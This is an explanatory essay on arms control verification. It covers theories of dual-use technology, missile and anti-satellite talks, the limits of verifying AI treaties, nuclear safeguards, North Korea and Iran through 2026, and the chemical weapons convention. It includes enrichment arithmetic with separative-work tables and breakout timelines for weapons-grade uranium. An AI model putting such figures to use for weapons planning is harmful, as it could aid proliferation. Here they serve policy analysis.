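| Distinguishability | Deployment | Different sites and patterns of use | Similar sites and patterns |
| Distinguishability | Conversion to military use | Slow | Fast |
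| Integration | Range of uses | Narrow | Wide |
| Integration | Cost of each further unit | High | Low |

A drone factory shows why integration matters. Suppose two states ban armed drones, and inspectors visit a civilian factory to confirm that it makes none. They may notice weaknesses that the factory's drones share with the army's unarmed drones, and learn how many military drones the factory could build in a war. They may also copy the design of a battery that gives the company an advantage over foreign competitors. An inspector at a nuclear plant learns much less about the rest of a country's forces. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal nuclear trade secrets, but did not mention any risk to the country's other defences.

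Vaynman and Volpe score integration separately for armies and the civilian economy, since the two can differ. Armies use artillery constantly, while civilians use it for little besides triggering controlled avalanches. Combining the two dimensions gives four zones, each with different obstacles.

| | Easy to tell apart | Hard to tell apart |
|---|---|---|
| **Few uses** | Permissive zone: 2 episodes, such as long-range rockets from 1970 | Detection problem: 6 episodes, such as nuclear technology |
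| **Many uses** | Disclosure problem: 16 episodes, such as warships and aircraft | "Dead zone": 5 episodes, such as cyber weapons |

The numbers come from a data set of 24 technologies that states have used as weapons or to carry weapons. It has 29 episodes because rockets, space technology, biology, drones and firearms each changed zone once. Military drones, for instance, were easy to tell apart from civilian ones until 2006, and the data set places drones in the dead zone from that year on.

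When violations were hard to detect, states accepted intrusive inspections, as they did for nuclear plants, or banned only something easy to see. The 1925 Geneva Protocol, for example, banned only the use of chemical and biological weapons in battle. When states worried that inspections would disclose too much, they often relied on their own intelligence services. Otherwise they restricted where inspectors could go. The Korean armistice, for example, let inspectors count weapons only at designated ports of entry.

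Neither solution works well in the dead zone, which contains cyber weapons, drones (since 2006), motor vehicles, space technology (since 1970) and biology (since 1953). Of these, only biology has a treaty, and that treaty has no inspection system.

Vaynman and Volpe find strong support for their theory in 23 episodes, moderate support in one and neither support nor contradiction in five. In three of those five, the winners of wars barred the losers from having airships, railcars or torpedoes, so technology may have had little to do with the result. In the other two, early firearms and hypersonic vehicles, other factors made limits unattractive.

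The count of 23 is weaker evidence than it looks because the scores are judgements. The published summary gives chemical technology and modern biology the same scores, rating both as hard to distinguish, with few military uses and many civilian ones. Yet it places chemistry under the detection problem and biology in the dead zone. Vaynman and Volpe justify chemistry's placement by citing the narrow military role of chemical weapons, but they describe the military role of biological weapons as narrow too. Both placements fit the treaties that states later signed, and knowing the outcome may have influenced the scoring. Motor vehicles count as strong support, although the summary mentions no attempt to limit them. If nobody tried, the lack of a treaty is little evidence of why treaties fail.

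Individual histories are better evidence, particularly when a technology changed while the rivals stayed the same.

### Long-range rockets, 1964 to the 1970s

In 1964 the United States proposed that both superpowers freeze their numbers of long-range missiles, bombers and missile defences. American satellites had already found the main sites of the Soviet space programme, but according to a 1962 intelligence estimate, the Soviet space and missile programmes shared "the same boosters and launching facilities". A rocket on its pad might be meant to carry a satellite or a warhead, so the United States asked to inspect both space and missile sites. The Soviet Union refused, and the talks failed.

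Over the next few years the two kinds of rocket diverged. Space rockets grew larger to lift heavier loads, and crews still launched them from well-known sites above ground. The armed forces moved their missiles into hardened underground silos. By 1971 American analysts could easily tell the two apart. The United States stopped demanding inspections, and the superpowers limited their missiles in the SALT agreements of 1972 and 1979. Each side checked the other's compliance with its own satellites and other intelligence.

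Vaynman has co-written two explanations of this change. In an appendix to *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman credit better satellites, which could reliably observe launchers but not missiles. The negotiators therefore limited silos and submarines, whereas the freeze would have limited missiles. Vaynman and Volpe argue that the rockets became easier to tell apart for reasons unrelated to better satellites, and that this removed the dual-use problem.

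The 1962 estimate favours the second account, since the analysts could already see the sites but could not tell what they were for. But the explanations are compatible, because a silo helps verification only if somebody can see it. Politics also changed, since a freeze in 1964 would have left the Soviet Union with fewer weapons than the United States, whereas by the 1970s the two were roughly equal. A missile deal therefore became easier to check, but that alone may not have been enough to produce one.

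### Anti-satellite weapons

Space technology moved in the opposite direction. Early satellites had few uses, and American intelligence was good at working out what each Soviet satellite did. When the superpowers agreed in the 1967 Outer Space Treaty to keep nuclear weapons out of orbit, they included no system to verify compliance. American officials expected to detect a violation themselves.

During the 1970s both countries turned to crewed space stations, which other spacecraft had to approach and dock with in orbit. This made peaceful spacecraft harder to tell apart from weapons, because a craft that can approach a satellite to repair it can also wreck it. Satellites also became more widely used, as armies came to depend on them for navigation and targeting and companies began to use them for shipping and surveying.

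The United States and the Soviet Union tried to ban anti-satellite weapons in 1978–79, 1981–82 and 1987–89. In the first round, Soviet negotiators asked that the American Space Shuttle count as a weapon. The Americans replied that they would not use it as one, but could not find a way to prove it. They also suspected that the Soviet Union would hide weapons on ordinary satellites. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that a complete ban was impossible to verify, and that inspections close enough to be useful could reveal too much about American systems.

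A government that wants a weapon for other reasons may use the difficulty of verification as an excuse, so the 1984 report is not conclusive by itself. The Carter administration's records are more persuasive because President Carter wanted a ban, yet his senior officials privately recognised in 1977 that one would be extremely difficult to verify.

The end of détente, the relaxation of tension between the superpowers, does not fully explain the failure of the anti-satellite talks either. The first talks stalled before the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan in December 1979, and the two governments signed the second SALT agreement in June of that year. In the late 1980s they again failed to agree on satellites while working out detailed inspections for missiles. These comparisons are the best evidence for the theory because relations between the two countries were the same for both sets of talks,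 but they do not rule out that one side valued anti-satellite weapons more.

Politics still matters in this account. An analysis in the online magazine War on the Rocks finds that arms control has been possible in both tense and calmer periods. Vaynman and Volpe suggest that China may consider limits only once it has caught up with the United States. If it catches up in long-range missiles, they expect verification to be manageable. Equality in cyber or space weapons would help much less, because neither side could check a deal safely.

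### Does AI belong in the dead zone?

Vaynman and Volpe conclude that efforts to control AI will face "insurmountable challenges". Military and civilian systems will look alike from outside, because only the code will show what a system is for. An inspector would have to look inside the system, and even a limited look could expose a great deal, because armies and companies will use similar AI in so many other products.

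Suppose a navy uses AI to find enemy ships in satellite pictures, and a fisheries agency uses nearly the same program to find illegal trawlers. The main differences may be the pictures used in training and what officials do with the results. An inspector would have to examine the navy's training pictures, the program's connections to other systems and perhaps the navy's orders to establish that its version has no part in targeting. The pictures alone might reveal how much the navy's satellites can see. In the game's terms, *c* could pass 1 well before *p* reached 1/3.

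This is a strong argument against relying on inspections to enforce a general ban on military AI, but the data set cannot confirm it. Vaynman and Volpe left out technologies that only form part of a weapon, improve its performance, support armed forces or help to manufacture other things. They had good reason to do so. Most of these technologies would have fallen in the dead zone, and no international agreement limits them, so including them would have made the theory look better, even though states may simply have had little to gain from limiting them. AI mostly belongs to this excluded group, and Vaynman and Volpe themselves call it an enabling technology, so their forecast extends the theory to a kind of technology they did not test. The closest cases in the data are cyber weapons and drones, for which states considered limits but agreed on none. Those cases support the forecast, but there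 are only two of them, and the data end in 2020.

The forecast also treats AI as one thing, although a treaty could limit just one part of it that inspectors can observe. In Coe and Vaynman's nuclear example, plants that produce bomb material are typically large, few, slow and hard to disguise. Turning the material into a bomb is a smaller job that a state could do quickly at any of many military bases and pass off as tests of ordinary explosives. A ban on producing the material would therefore need less intrusive inspections than a ban on assembling bombs. Similarly, the SALT negotiators limited launchers because satellites could not reliably count missiles.

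The most likely equivalent in AI is computing hardware, because developers need very large numbers of specialised chips to train frontier models, and chips are physical objects that inspectors can count. A building full of chips may be easy to find, but inspectors may not be able to tell whether a hospital or an army will use the model inside. Limits on hardware would therefore work best if they applied to every large model, whatever its purpose.

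Coe and Vaynman discuss a comparable option from the 1930s. The great powers could have banned the manufacture of all motor vehicles, civilian and military. This would have removed the need to tell a lorry from an army transport, but it would also have deprived civilians of motor vehicles. A limit on all large AI models would be less drastic, but it too would give up civilian benefits to make the military limit easier to check. Governments would accept that only if they thought the largest models were dangerous enough. The limit would also miss small military systems that need few chips, such as target recognition on a drone.

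A narrow treaty can still run into the disclosure problem. Two states might agree to keep AI out of decisions to launch nuclear weapons, a highly specialised use. But an inspector checking compliance would have to examine the launch system, which is one of a government's most closely guarded secrets. A technology with few uses is safer to inspect only if those uses are not highly sensitive.

Vaynman and Volpe also suggest avoiding inspections by banning certain acts rather than limiting the technology. States could agree not to disable each other's satellites or attack hospitals' computer networks, whether or not they use AI. Nobody would need to open a laboratory to inspectors or hand over code, so *c* would be close to zero, and *p* would become the chance of tracing an attack to the government that ordered it.

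The chance of identifying an attacker depends on the weapon. If a missile destroys a satellite, other states can usually track the launch and the debris. If a computer program disables a hospital, investigators may take months to identify the attacker, or may never do so. Vaynman and Volpe acknowledge another drawback, that other states can respond only after the damage is done. A country can recover from an attack on one hospital and punish whoever was responsible, but a rule enforced only after an attack offers much less protection when the attack is so destructive that the victim could not respond.

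## How far has the nuclear non-proliferation system worked?

Nine states have nuclear weapons, far fewer than American leaders feared in the 1960s. Only one of the nine, North Korea, had promised under the Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT) not to build them. The treaty and its inspectors helped keep the number low, but so did American alliances and threats, and it is hard to say how much each contributed. The system has been better at catching violations than at ending them. North Korea left the treaty and tested a bomb, and since June 2025 inspectors have been unable to account for Iran's enriched uranium.

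### The Baruch Plan

The first American plan went much further than inspection. In January 1946 the US secretary of state appointed a committee under his deputy, Dean Acheson. Its advisers included David Lilienthal, who ran a large public power company, and Robert Oppenheimer, who had led the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. Their proposal, the State Department's *Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy* (1946), divided nuclear work into "safe" and "dangerous" activities. Governments could keep the safe work, such as using radioactive materials in medicine. An international Atomic Development Authority would own the uranium and run the mines and plants that could lead to a bomb.

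The advisers doubted that inspectors could police dangerous plants that were nationally owned. A plant that makes reactor fuel can also make bomb material, so inspectors would have to guess its owner's intentions. Under international ownership, a national enrichment plant would itself be a violation, whatever its stated purpose, and inspectors would only need to find it. A history from the Y-12 National Security Complex, an American nuclear weapons plant, says today's IAEA inspectors use the methods that the advisers thought unsuitable.

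President Truman chose the financier Bernard Baruch to present the plan to the United Nations. Baruch kept the international authority, which would have "managerial control or ownership" of all dangerous activities, according to the text of his speech in Atomic Archive's *The Baruch Plan*. His one major change was to enforcement. Violators would face "immediate and certain" punishment, which no permanent member of the Security Council could veto, according to OSTI's *international control*, a history from the US Energy Department. The United States would give up its bombs only after the system was working.

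Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the opposite order, with governments first banning atomic weapons and destroying existing ones. The American plan would have required the Soviet Union to open its territory and stop its own programme while the United States still had bombs. Under Gromyko's plan, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check that the Soviet Union was not building some. The Soviet Union also refused to give up its veto. At the end of 1946 the UN's atomic energy commission endorsed Baruch's proposals by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the Soviet veto in the Security Council blocked them.

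Better terms might not have changed Stalin's mind. The Wilson Center's *The Soviet Union and the Baruch Plan* describes documents from his papers showing that he approved the principle of international inspection in November 1946, after the Americans criticised Soviet proposals for leaving it out. But in August 1945 he had started a crash programme to build a bomb, and Gromyko said forty years later that he was certain Stalin would not have given it up. In 1947 the Soviet Union proposed that states keep their own nuclear plants and let international inspectors visit them. A former adviser to the French delegation wrote in the IAEA Bulletin (1986) that this proposal closely resembled the treaty governments signed two decades later.

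### The treaty's bargain

By the end of 1953 the Soviet Union and Britain had tested atomic bombs, and international ownership was no longer realistic. That December, in his "Atoms for Peace" speech, President Eisenhower proposed that the nuclear powers give uranium to a new agency, which would put it to peaceful use. The IAEA opened in 1957 to promote nuclear energy and to check that states did not use its help for military purposes. The United States and other suppliers also exported research reactors and trained foreign scientists. Critics have long argued that this spread some of the skills needed to build a bomb. Defenders reply that other countries would have acquired those skills anyway, and that the aid gave suppliers a right to inspect.

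The NPT, which governments signed in 1968 and which took effect in 1970, turned this exchange into a general bargain.

| Article | What members promise |
|---|---|
| II | States without nuclear weapons will not make or acquire them |
| III | Those states will accept IAEA safeguards on their nuclear material |
| IV | All members may use nuclear energy peacefully and will help each other to do so |
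| VI | All members will negotiate in good faith to end the nuclear arms race and to disarm |

Article IV does not say which technologies count as peaceful. Many governments read it as covering enrichment, which makes reactor fuel, as long as inspectors can check the plant. A state can therefore come close to building a bomb without breaking the treaty. *Artificial Intelligence and Nuclear Weapons Proliferation* (Allison and Herzog, 2025) calls this strategy hedging. A government builds up technical ability under the legal cover of a civilian programme and postpones deciding whether to build a weapon. Article X also lets a member leave on three months' notice if it decides that extraordinary events have endangered its supreme interests.

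### How safeguards work

Safeguards are the accounting and inspections the IAEA uses to check that nuclear material stays in peaceful use. They resemble the checks on the ink factory's solvent, but they cover a whole country, and much smaller amounts matter.

A government begins by declaring where its nuclear material is, how much it has, and how the plants that handle it work. Each plant then keeps accounts. Suppose a fuel plant starts the year with 500 kg of enriched uranium, receives 300 kg and ships 350 kg. It should have 450 kg left. If the operator finds only 449 kg, the missing kilogram could be a measurement error, dust in the pipes or theft.

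Between visits, inspectors rely on numbered seals on containers and cameras in storage rooms. If a seal is broken, somebody has to measure the contents again, though the break does not prove theft. During a visit, inspectors compare the plant's books with the government's reports, count the containers, weigh a random selection and send small samples to a laboratory. They also check that the building matches its declared design, because an extra pipe could carry material past the measuring equipment.

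The IAEA judges losses against a "significant quantity", the approximate amount from which a state might be able to make one bomb, allowing for waste during manufacture. For uranium, this amount depends on how much uranium-235 the material contains, because this is the form that can sustain the chain reaction in a bomb. Inspectors aim to detect the loss of a significant quantity sooner if a state could turn the material into a weapon more quickly.

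| Material | Significant quantity | Detection goal |
|---|---|---|
| Separated plutonium | 8 kg of plutonium | One month |
| Highly enriched uranium (at least 20% uranium-235) | 25 kg of uranium-235 | One month |
| Plutonium in used reactor fuel | 8 kg of plutonium | Three months |
| Low-enriched uranium | 75 kg of uranium-235 | One year |

Some critics think these quantities are too high, since the bomb that destroyed Nagasaki contained only about 6 kg of plutonium. Large plants are a more serious problem. At full capacity, Japan's reprocessing plant at Rokkasho would separate about eight tonnes of plutonium a year from used fuel. A 1% measurement error would be 80 kg, or ten significant quantities. Inspectors could not rely on accounts alone at such a plant, so they also need instruments that monitor it continuously.

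### Why 20% is most of the way to 90%

Natural uranium contains about 0.7% uranium-235. Most power reactors use uranium enriched to between 3% and 5%, while bomb designers prefer about 90%. Enriching natural uranium to reactor grade takes most of the work needed to reach 90%.

About seven in every 1,000 atoms of natural uranium are uranium-235. To enrich the uranium to 5% uranium-235, a plant has to remove about 860 of the other atoms. Reaching 20% means removing 105 more, reaching 60% another 23, and reaching 90% only about four more. This count ignores the uranium-235 that a plant loses in its waste.

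A fuller calculation uses separative work units (SWU), which measure the effort of enrichment. Each batch of uranium has a value per kilogram, *V*(*x*) = (2*x* − 1) ln[*x*/(1 − *x*)], where *x* is the fraction of uranium-235. The work equals the total value of the product and the waste, minus the total value of the starting material. The figures below are for one significant quantity, 25 kg of uranium-235 in uranium enriched to 90%. They assume that natural uranium contains 0.711% uranium-235 and the waste contains 0.3% at every stage.

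| Starting material | Uranium needed (kg) | Work left (SWU) | Share of work already done |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural uranium | 6,062 | 5,359 | 0% |
| 5% enriched | 530 | 1,543 | 71% |
| 20% enriched | 126 | 513 | 90% |
| 60% enriched | 42 | 126 | 98% |

A plant with a capacity of 5,000 separative work units (SWU) a year would take about 13 months to make enough weapons-grade uranium for one bomb from natural uranium. It would take about 16 weeks starting from uranium enriched to 5%, five weeks from 20% and nine days from 60%. Engineers would also need time to rearrange the centrifuges, the spinning machines that enrich the uranium, and to turn the product into a weapon. Even so, a plant with 60% material could finish enriching it between two monthly inspections.

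### Repairs after India and Iraq

In 1974 India tested what it called a peaceful nuclear explosive. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied for peaceful use, with heavy water from the United States. India had never joined the NPT, so the test did not violate the treaty, but it alarmed the countries that sold nuclear technology. They formed the Nuclear Suppliers Group, which published its first guidelines in 1978. Its members agree to sell certain nuclear items only under safeguards and to be especially careful with enrichment and reprocessing equipment. The group is not based on a treaty and cannot punish members that ignore the guidelines. In 2008, at American urging, it exempted India from the rule that a buyer must accept safeguards on all its nuclear material. Supporters said this would bring more Indian reactors under inspection, while critics said it rewarded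 India for staying outside the treaty.

Iraq had joined the treaty, and inspectors who regularly visited its declared facilities at Tuwaitha, near Baghdad, found the reactor fuel where it should have been. After Iraq's defeat in the Gulf War of 1991, inspectors discovered a large secret weapons programme, which Iraq had expanded after Israel bombed one of its reactors in 1981. Some of the work had taken place in other buildings at Tuwaitha. Before the war, inspectors had little means of finding anything Iraq had not declared.

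The IAEA responded with the Additional Protocol of 1997. States that accept it must also report on uranium mines, workshops that make centrifuge parts and certain research. Inspectors can visit more places, often with only 24 hours' notice, and can wipe surfaces for invisible traces of uranium, which may show how highly enriched the uranium is. However, the protocol is voluntary. Iran signed it in 2003 and applied it for two periods, but never ratified it.

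Allison and Herzog note that detection has tended to improve in jumps after crises like the one in Iraq, while commercial technology that could help a secret programme improves all the time. They worry that AI could replace some of the expertise that bomb-makers have needed. Their simulation starts detection at a score of 50 and evasion at 20, then lets evasion grow faster. Both scores are assumptions, so the simulation can illustrate how the inspectors' lead might disappear but cannot predict when. AI can also help inspectors search satellite pictures. A state with perfect instructions would still need plutonium or highly enriched uranium.

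### North Korea's exit

Inspectors found evidence early on that North Korea had understated its plutonium separation. North Korea joined the treaty in 1985, and in its first full declaration, in 1992, it reported separating about 90 grams of plutonium on a single occasion. The IAEA's samples suggested that it had done so several times. When the agency asked to inspect two suspected waste sites in 1993, North Korea refused and announced that it would leave the treaty, but it suspended its withdrawal a day before the withdrawal was due to take effect.

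Under a 1994 deal with the United States, North Korea froze its plutonium production in return for fuel oil and a promise of two power reactors. The deal collapsed in 2002 after American officials accused North Korea of running a secret enrichment programme. North Korea then expelled the inspectors, announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003 and tested its first bomb in October 2006.

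Critics of the deal say that North Korea was cheating and never meant to disarm. Defenders point out that the plutonium plants stayed shut for eight years, and that the United States was slow to deliver what it had promised. These claims are compatible, since a state can freeze one programme while hiding another. The Security Council imposed sanctions only after the 2006 test, partly because China had opposed them earlier. Baruch had wanted to remove the veto to prevent this kind of delay. But even a unanimous council would have had to consider North Korea's artillery, which could hit Seoul.

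### Iran

Inspectors once had unusually good access in Iran and now have almost none. Iran says its nuclear programme has always been peaceful, but the IAEA and Western governments say it had an organised weapons programme until 2003, according to the Los Angeles Times' *U.N. watchdog hasn't been able to verify Iran's stockpile* (2025). In a 2015 deal with six powers, Iran agreed to enrich uranium to no more than 3.67% and to keep only about 200 kg of it, in return for sanctions relief. Under the enrichment table's assumptions, that amount was roughly a quarter of what Iran would have needed for one bomb.

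Opponents of the deal objected that its main limits would expire after 10 to 15 years. President Trump withdrew the United States in 2018, when the IAEA was still reporting that Iran was complying with the main limits. Iran began to exceed them in 2019 and was enriching uranium to 60% by 2021.

By June 2025 Iran had 440.9 kg of uranium enriched to as much as 60%. This was enough for ten weapons if Iran enriched it further, at about 42 kg (one "significant quantity") per weapon. On 12 June the IAEA's board found Iran in breach of its obligations for not explaining traces of uranium at undeclared sites. Israel attacked Iran the next day, and the United States soon joined. The bombing destroyed or badly damaged Iran's three enrichment plants, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council* (2026).

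The United States and Israel began a second war against Iran on 28 February 2026, and a ceasefire followed in April. Accounts differ on whether the war is over. The Arms Control Association's *Trump Casts Doubt on Iran Talks* (2026) says a memorandum ended it in June, while The Times of Israel's *Qatar touts efforts to revive US-Iran talks despite months-long deadlock* (2026) reports that the memorandum soon unravelled. On 12 November Trump said the United States did not need a deal with Iran.

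Before June 2025, inspectors visited Iranian facilities almost every day, according to The Business Times' *Iran extends shutout of nuclear work with US war deadlocked* (2026). Iran has kept them out of the bombed sites since then. In November 2026, IAEA director general Rafael Grossi reported that the agency could not rule out that Iran had diverted some of its declared material. He also noted regular traffic near tunnels at Isfahan, where Iran may be storing its most highly enriched uranium. Inspectors had planned to visit a new enrichment facility in the Isfahan complex on the day Israel attacked, and they still do not know its condition.

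The best evidence that the strikes worked is that Iran does not seem to have rebuilt the damaged plants. Grossi told the Security Council on 28 October that the IAEA had seen no repair work on them since June 2025, as La Nouvelle Tribune's *Nucléaire : Téhéran refuse l'accès à ses sites touchés à l'AIEA* (2026) reports. But this does not rule out a secret plant elsewhere, and a small one would be enough because uranium enriched to 60% needs so little further enrichment. The strikes destroyed much of Iran's capacity, but they also led Iran to stop the inspections that could have shown what remained, so nobody outside Iran can now be confident that it is further from a bomb than before.

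Iran's Deputy Foreign Minister Kazem Gharibabadi said in November that inspectors could return only after the war had definitely ended and Iran's conditions had been met. He suggested that the inspectors' request was probably meant to measure how well American weapons had worked. A government with something to hide would benefit from making this claim, but the bombing did increase what Iran stands to lose by admitting inspectors, which is *c* in the previous section's game.

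Punishment has not restored inspectors' access either. The 2015 deal with Iran allowed UN sanctions to return without a Russian or Chinese veto, and European governments used this mechanism in September 2025. Iran then suspended cooperation with the IAEA. On 9 September 2026 the agency's board voted 23 to 3, with eight abstentions, to report Iran to the Security Council for the first time in 20 years. Russia and China voted against, and either can veto new penalties in the Council.

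As of early December 2026, Iran is still a member of the NPT. Kommersant's *Парламент Ирана готов «в кратчайшие сроки» выйти из ДНЯО* (2026) reports that the head of the Iranian parliament's national security committee says parliament could quickly pass a law to leave the treaty if the leadership decided to.

### Why did so few states build the bomb?

In March 1963 President Kennedy said he feared there might be ten nuclear powers by 1970 instead of four, and 15 or 20 by 1975. The four were the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France. China, India, Pakistan, Israel and North Korea have since joined them. South Africa built six bombs and dismantled them, while Belarus, Kazakhstan and Ukraine gave up the Soviet weapons on their territory.

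Kennedy was describing what might happen if efforts to stop the spread of nuclear weapons failed, so today's lower number of nuclear-armed states could mean that those efforts succeeded or that the danger was smaller than he thought. Comparing members of the treaty with non-members does not show which explanation is right, because India, Pakistan and Israel stayed out to keep the option of a bomb, while many members had never wanted one. Similarly, people who sign a pledge not to smoke would probably smoke less than others even if the pledge had no effect.

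Matthew Fuhrmann and Yonatan Lupu tried to correct for this selection problem in *Do Arms Control Treaties Work?* (2016). They compared the nuclear behaviour of states that had and had not ratified the NPT, using each government's record on other treaties to estimate how willing it was to make such commitments. After this adjustment, ratification was still associated with a lower rate of proliferation. This is some of the best statistical evidence that the treaty matters, but a government's record on other treaties is an imperfect guide to whether it secretly wants a bomb. A government that had just lost interest in nuclear weapons would be likely to join the NPT and comply with it. Few states have ever tried to build a bomb, so the size of the effect is also uncertain.

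American protection is another explanation. Japan and West Germany could have built nuclear weapons but relied on the United States to deter attacks on them. Alliances do not always prevent proliferation, however, since Britain and France built bombs while in NATO.

The United States could also put pressure on allies by threatening to withdraw its protection. In the mid-1970s South Korea planned to buy a French plant that could have separated plutonium, but dropped the purchase after American officials warned that it would endanger the alliance. Coe and Vaynman argued in 2015 that the United States and the Soviet Union worked together to hold back other states, including their own allies, and that the NPT was part of this arrangement. If they are right, it makes little sense to treat the treaty and superpower pressure as competing explanations.

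Some governments had their own reasons not to build nuclear weapons. In *Nuclear Logics* (2007), the political scientist Etel Solingen argues that leaders who depended on foreign trade and investment avoided nuclear weapons because a bomb would have put both at risk. Sweden, which had no formal alliance with the United States, had largely abandoned its weapons plans by the time it signed the NPT in 1968. The treaty cannot have caused that decision, though it gave Sweden a way to prove it to others. The treaty probably mattered most to undecided governments and least to those that thought they needed a bomb to survive.

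### Is the treaty unfair?

India has long called the NPT's exception for five nuclear powers discriminatory. *Iran considers leaving the nuclear non-proliferation treaty* (Khatiri, 2026) reports that the Paydari Front, an Iranian hardline faction, made the same complaint in October 2026 when it called for Iran to leave the treaty. The critics also say that the five have not kept their promise to negotiate disarmament, because they are modernising their arsenals almost sixty years after making it.

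Defenders reply that states without nuclear weapons benefit mainly from each other's restraint. Brazil is safer if Argentina has no bomb, whatever the United States does. They also point out that Article VI sets no deadline, and that the number of nuclear warheads worldwide has fallen from about 70,000 in 1986 to about 12,000. This is a good argument for staying in the treaty, but it does little to excuse the nuclear powers. Most of the reductions came from deals between Washington and Moscow, and the last treaty that limited their arsenals has expired.

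The two sides met again at the treaty's 2026 review conference in New York, which ended on 22 May without an agreed document. It was the third failure in a row, after 2015 and 2022. The conference president, Do Hung Viet of Vietnam, did not put the final draft forward because he saw no consensus. *2026 NPT Review Conference Stymied by Disputes* (Flatoff and Kimball, 2026) reports that the United States insisted on a line saying that Iran could never seek nuclear weapons. Iran rejected that line and objected that the draft no longer condemned the attacks on its nuclear facilities.

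Iran was one obstacle to agreement, but Chatham House's *Global cooperation on nuclear disarmament looks even further away* (2026) also blames the nuclear powers' reluctance to discuss disarmament seriously. Flatoff and Kimball found that the five powers had worked together to remove specific commitments from the draft while criticising each other's arsenals. The United Nations' *Review Conference Ends without Consensus Outcome amid Rising Nuclear Risks* (2026) lists some of what was removed, including references to a ban on using nuclear weapons first and to human control over them. Even if the members had agreed on the final draft, it would have required little of the nuclear powers.

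The review conference's failure to agree on a final document did not change any state's legal obligations. The treaty still has 191 parties, who will hold their next review conference in 2031. No state left after the conferences of 2015 and 2022 failed, so the lack of a document is weak evidence about whether the treaty will survive. An Iranian withdrawal would be more serious, because Iran would be the second state to build up its nuclear abilities as a member and then leave.

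## Why was the chemical weapons ban easier to check than the biological one?

An army needs tonnes of a chemical weapon, and the factories that make it leave evidence for inspectors to find. A biological weapon can start from one tube of germs, and the equipment for growing them also makes vaccines. This is the main reason the Chemical Weapons Convention has inspectors and a staff of about 500, while the Biological Weapons Convention has no inspectors and a support office of four. Politics also mattered, because governments signed the biological treaty in 1972, when the Soviet Union still refused to let foreign inspectors in. By the time they signed the chemical treaty in 1993, the Cold War was over and the chemical industry supported the treaty.

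### Declarations and routine inspections

The chemical treaty puts the chemicals that most worried its drafters on three lists, called schedules. The rules are stricter for chemicals with fewer civilian uses.

| List | Examples | Civilian use | Yearly amount above which inspectors may visit a plant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Schedule 1 | Sarin, VX, mustard gas | Little or none | Generally 100 grams made |
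| Schedule 2 | Thiodiglycol | Some | Usually 10 tonnes made, processed or used |
| Schedule 3 | Phosgene, an ingredient of plastics | Large | 200 tonnes made |
| Unlisted organic chemicals | Many industrial products | Large | 200 tonnes made |

The imaginary ink factory used 36 tonnes of thiodiglycol a year, so inspectors could visit it. They would have no reason to visit a university chemist who kept a bottle of it.

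Companies report what they make and use to their own government, which passes the figures to the OPCW, and the OPCW chooses which plants to visit. A Schedule 2 plant gets at least 48 hours' notice of a visit of up to four days, while a Schedule 3 plant gets five days' notice of a visit of up to one day. India's national authority for the treaty, NACWC, explains that plant staff first brief the inspectors for up to three hours on the plant's work, its safety rules and what is confidential. The inspectors may then enter the site, question people and read records. They check whether the declared figures are right and whether the plant is secretly making any Schedule 1 chemicals. They send samples that need outside analysis to independent laboratories, which must keep passing the OPCW's tests to stay on its approved list, as WFUNA notes.

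Before the COVID-19 pandemic, the OPCW inspected about 240 industrial plants a year out of roughly 5,000, so an average plant could expect an inspection about once in 20 years. Plants with Schedule 1 or 2 chemicals were inspected more often. The plants that could most easily switch to making weapons may be small, flexible ones that make no scheduled chemicals, and inspectors seldom visit those.

### Managed access and challenge inspections

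Managed access rules let the host of an inspection hide unrelated secrets, such as a company's recipes, if it makes every reasonable effort to answer the inspectors' question another way. Britain developed much of the method by practising inspections at its own military sites. Other countries ran trials too, and the Conference on Disarmament's records for 1992 include a Spanish report on one.

During such an inspection, staff may lock away papers, cover equipment, log off computers and ask the inspectors to pick some buildings at random instead of entering all of them. They may also limit chemical analysis to checking for chemicals on the schedules and their breakdown products. If a firm uses a secret catalyst, a full analysis of a swab from its equipment would reveal it. An instrument that only compares the swab with a library of weapons chemicals would detect any traces of sarin without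 revealing the catalyst. In the earlier game with inspectors, limiting the analysis this way lowers *c*, the secrets lost, and barely changes *p*, the chance of catching a cheat. The treaty's annex on protecting confidential information is as binding as its main articles, according to the US Chemical Weapons Convention Web Site's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention*.

Managed access matters most in challenge inspections, which exist for places that nobody has declared. Any member can demand one anywhere on another member's territory, and the host may not refuse. The OPCW's 41-member Executive Council can stop an abusive request, but only by a three-quarters vote within 12 hours. The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors arrive. After they arrive, it must bring them to the edge of the site within 36 hours and let them inside within 108. They can stay for up to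 84 hours. The delay gives a cheat time to remove a few bottles, but probably not to clean every trace from a factory, and inspectors can watch the exits while they wait.

Few treaties grant such a strong right of inspection on paper, yet no member used it in the first 25 years. A government that demands an inspection may have to reveal how its spies found the site, and if the inspectors find nothing, the accused government will claim it was innocent. Some American officials and analysts feared that the right would stop deterring anyone if nobody used it. It may still deter some cheats, but there is no good way to measure that.

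### Why chemical companies helped

Chemical companies had their own reasons to support the treaty. Iraq used imported ingredients to make the gas it dropped on Iranians and Kurds in the 1980s, and Western firms did not want the public to associate them with such attacks. They also preferred one set of international rules to many national export controls. In 1989 company representatives met officials from more than 60 countries in Canberra, and several firms let governments rehearse inspections at their plants. Industry associations then helped work out the reporting thresholds and how to protect trade secrets.

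The treaty also restricts trade in listed chemicals with countries that stay outside it. The American industry association warned that its members could lose up to $600 million a year in exports if the United States did not join. This was a lobby's estimate, but it gave senators a commercial reason to vote for inspections of American factories. The Senate approved the treaty on 24 April 1997, five days before it took effect.

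### Destroyed stockpiles, Syria and Novichok

On 7 July 2023 the OPCW confirmed the destruction of the last declared stockpile, bringing the total it had verified since 1997 to 72,304 tonnes of chemical weapons. Russia had declared roughly 40,000 tonnes and the United States nearly 30,000, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Completes Landmark CWC Destruction*. Both countries finished years after their final deadline of 2012. Egypt, Israel, North Korea and South Sudan remain outside the treaty.

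The OPCW could count only what governments declared. Syria joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 2013, after a sarin attack killed hundreds of people near Damascus and the United States threatened air strikes. Syria gave up about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, but investigators later found that its forces kept using sarin and chlorine. Chlorine is not on the convention's schedules of controlled chemicals, so routine inspections could not have kept it from the Syrian air force.

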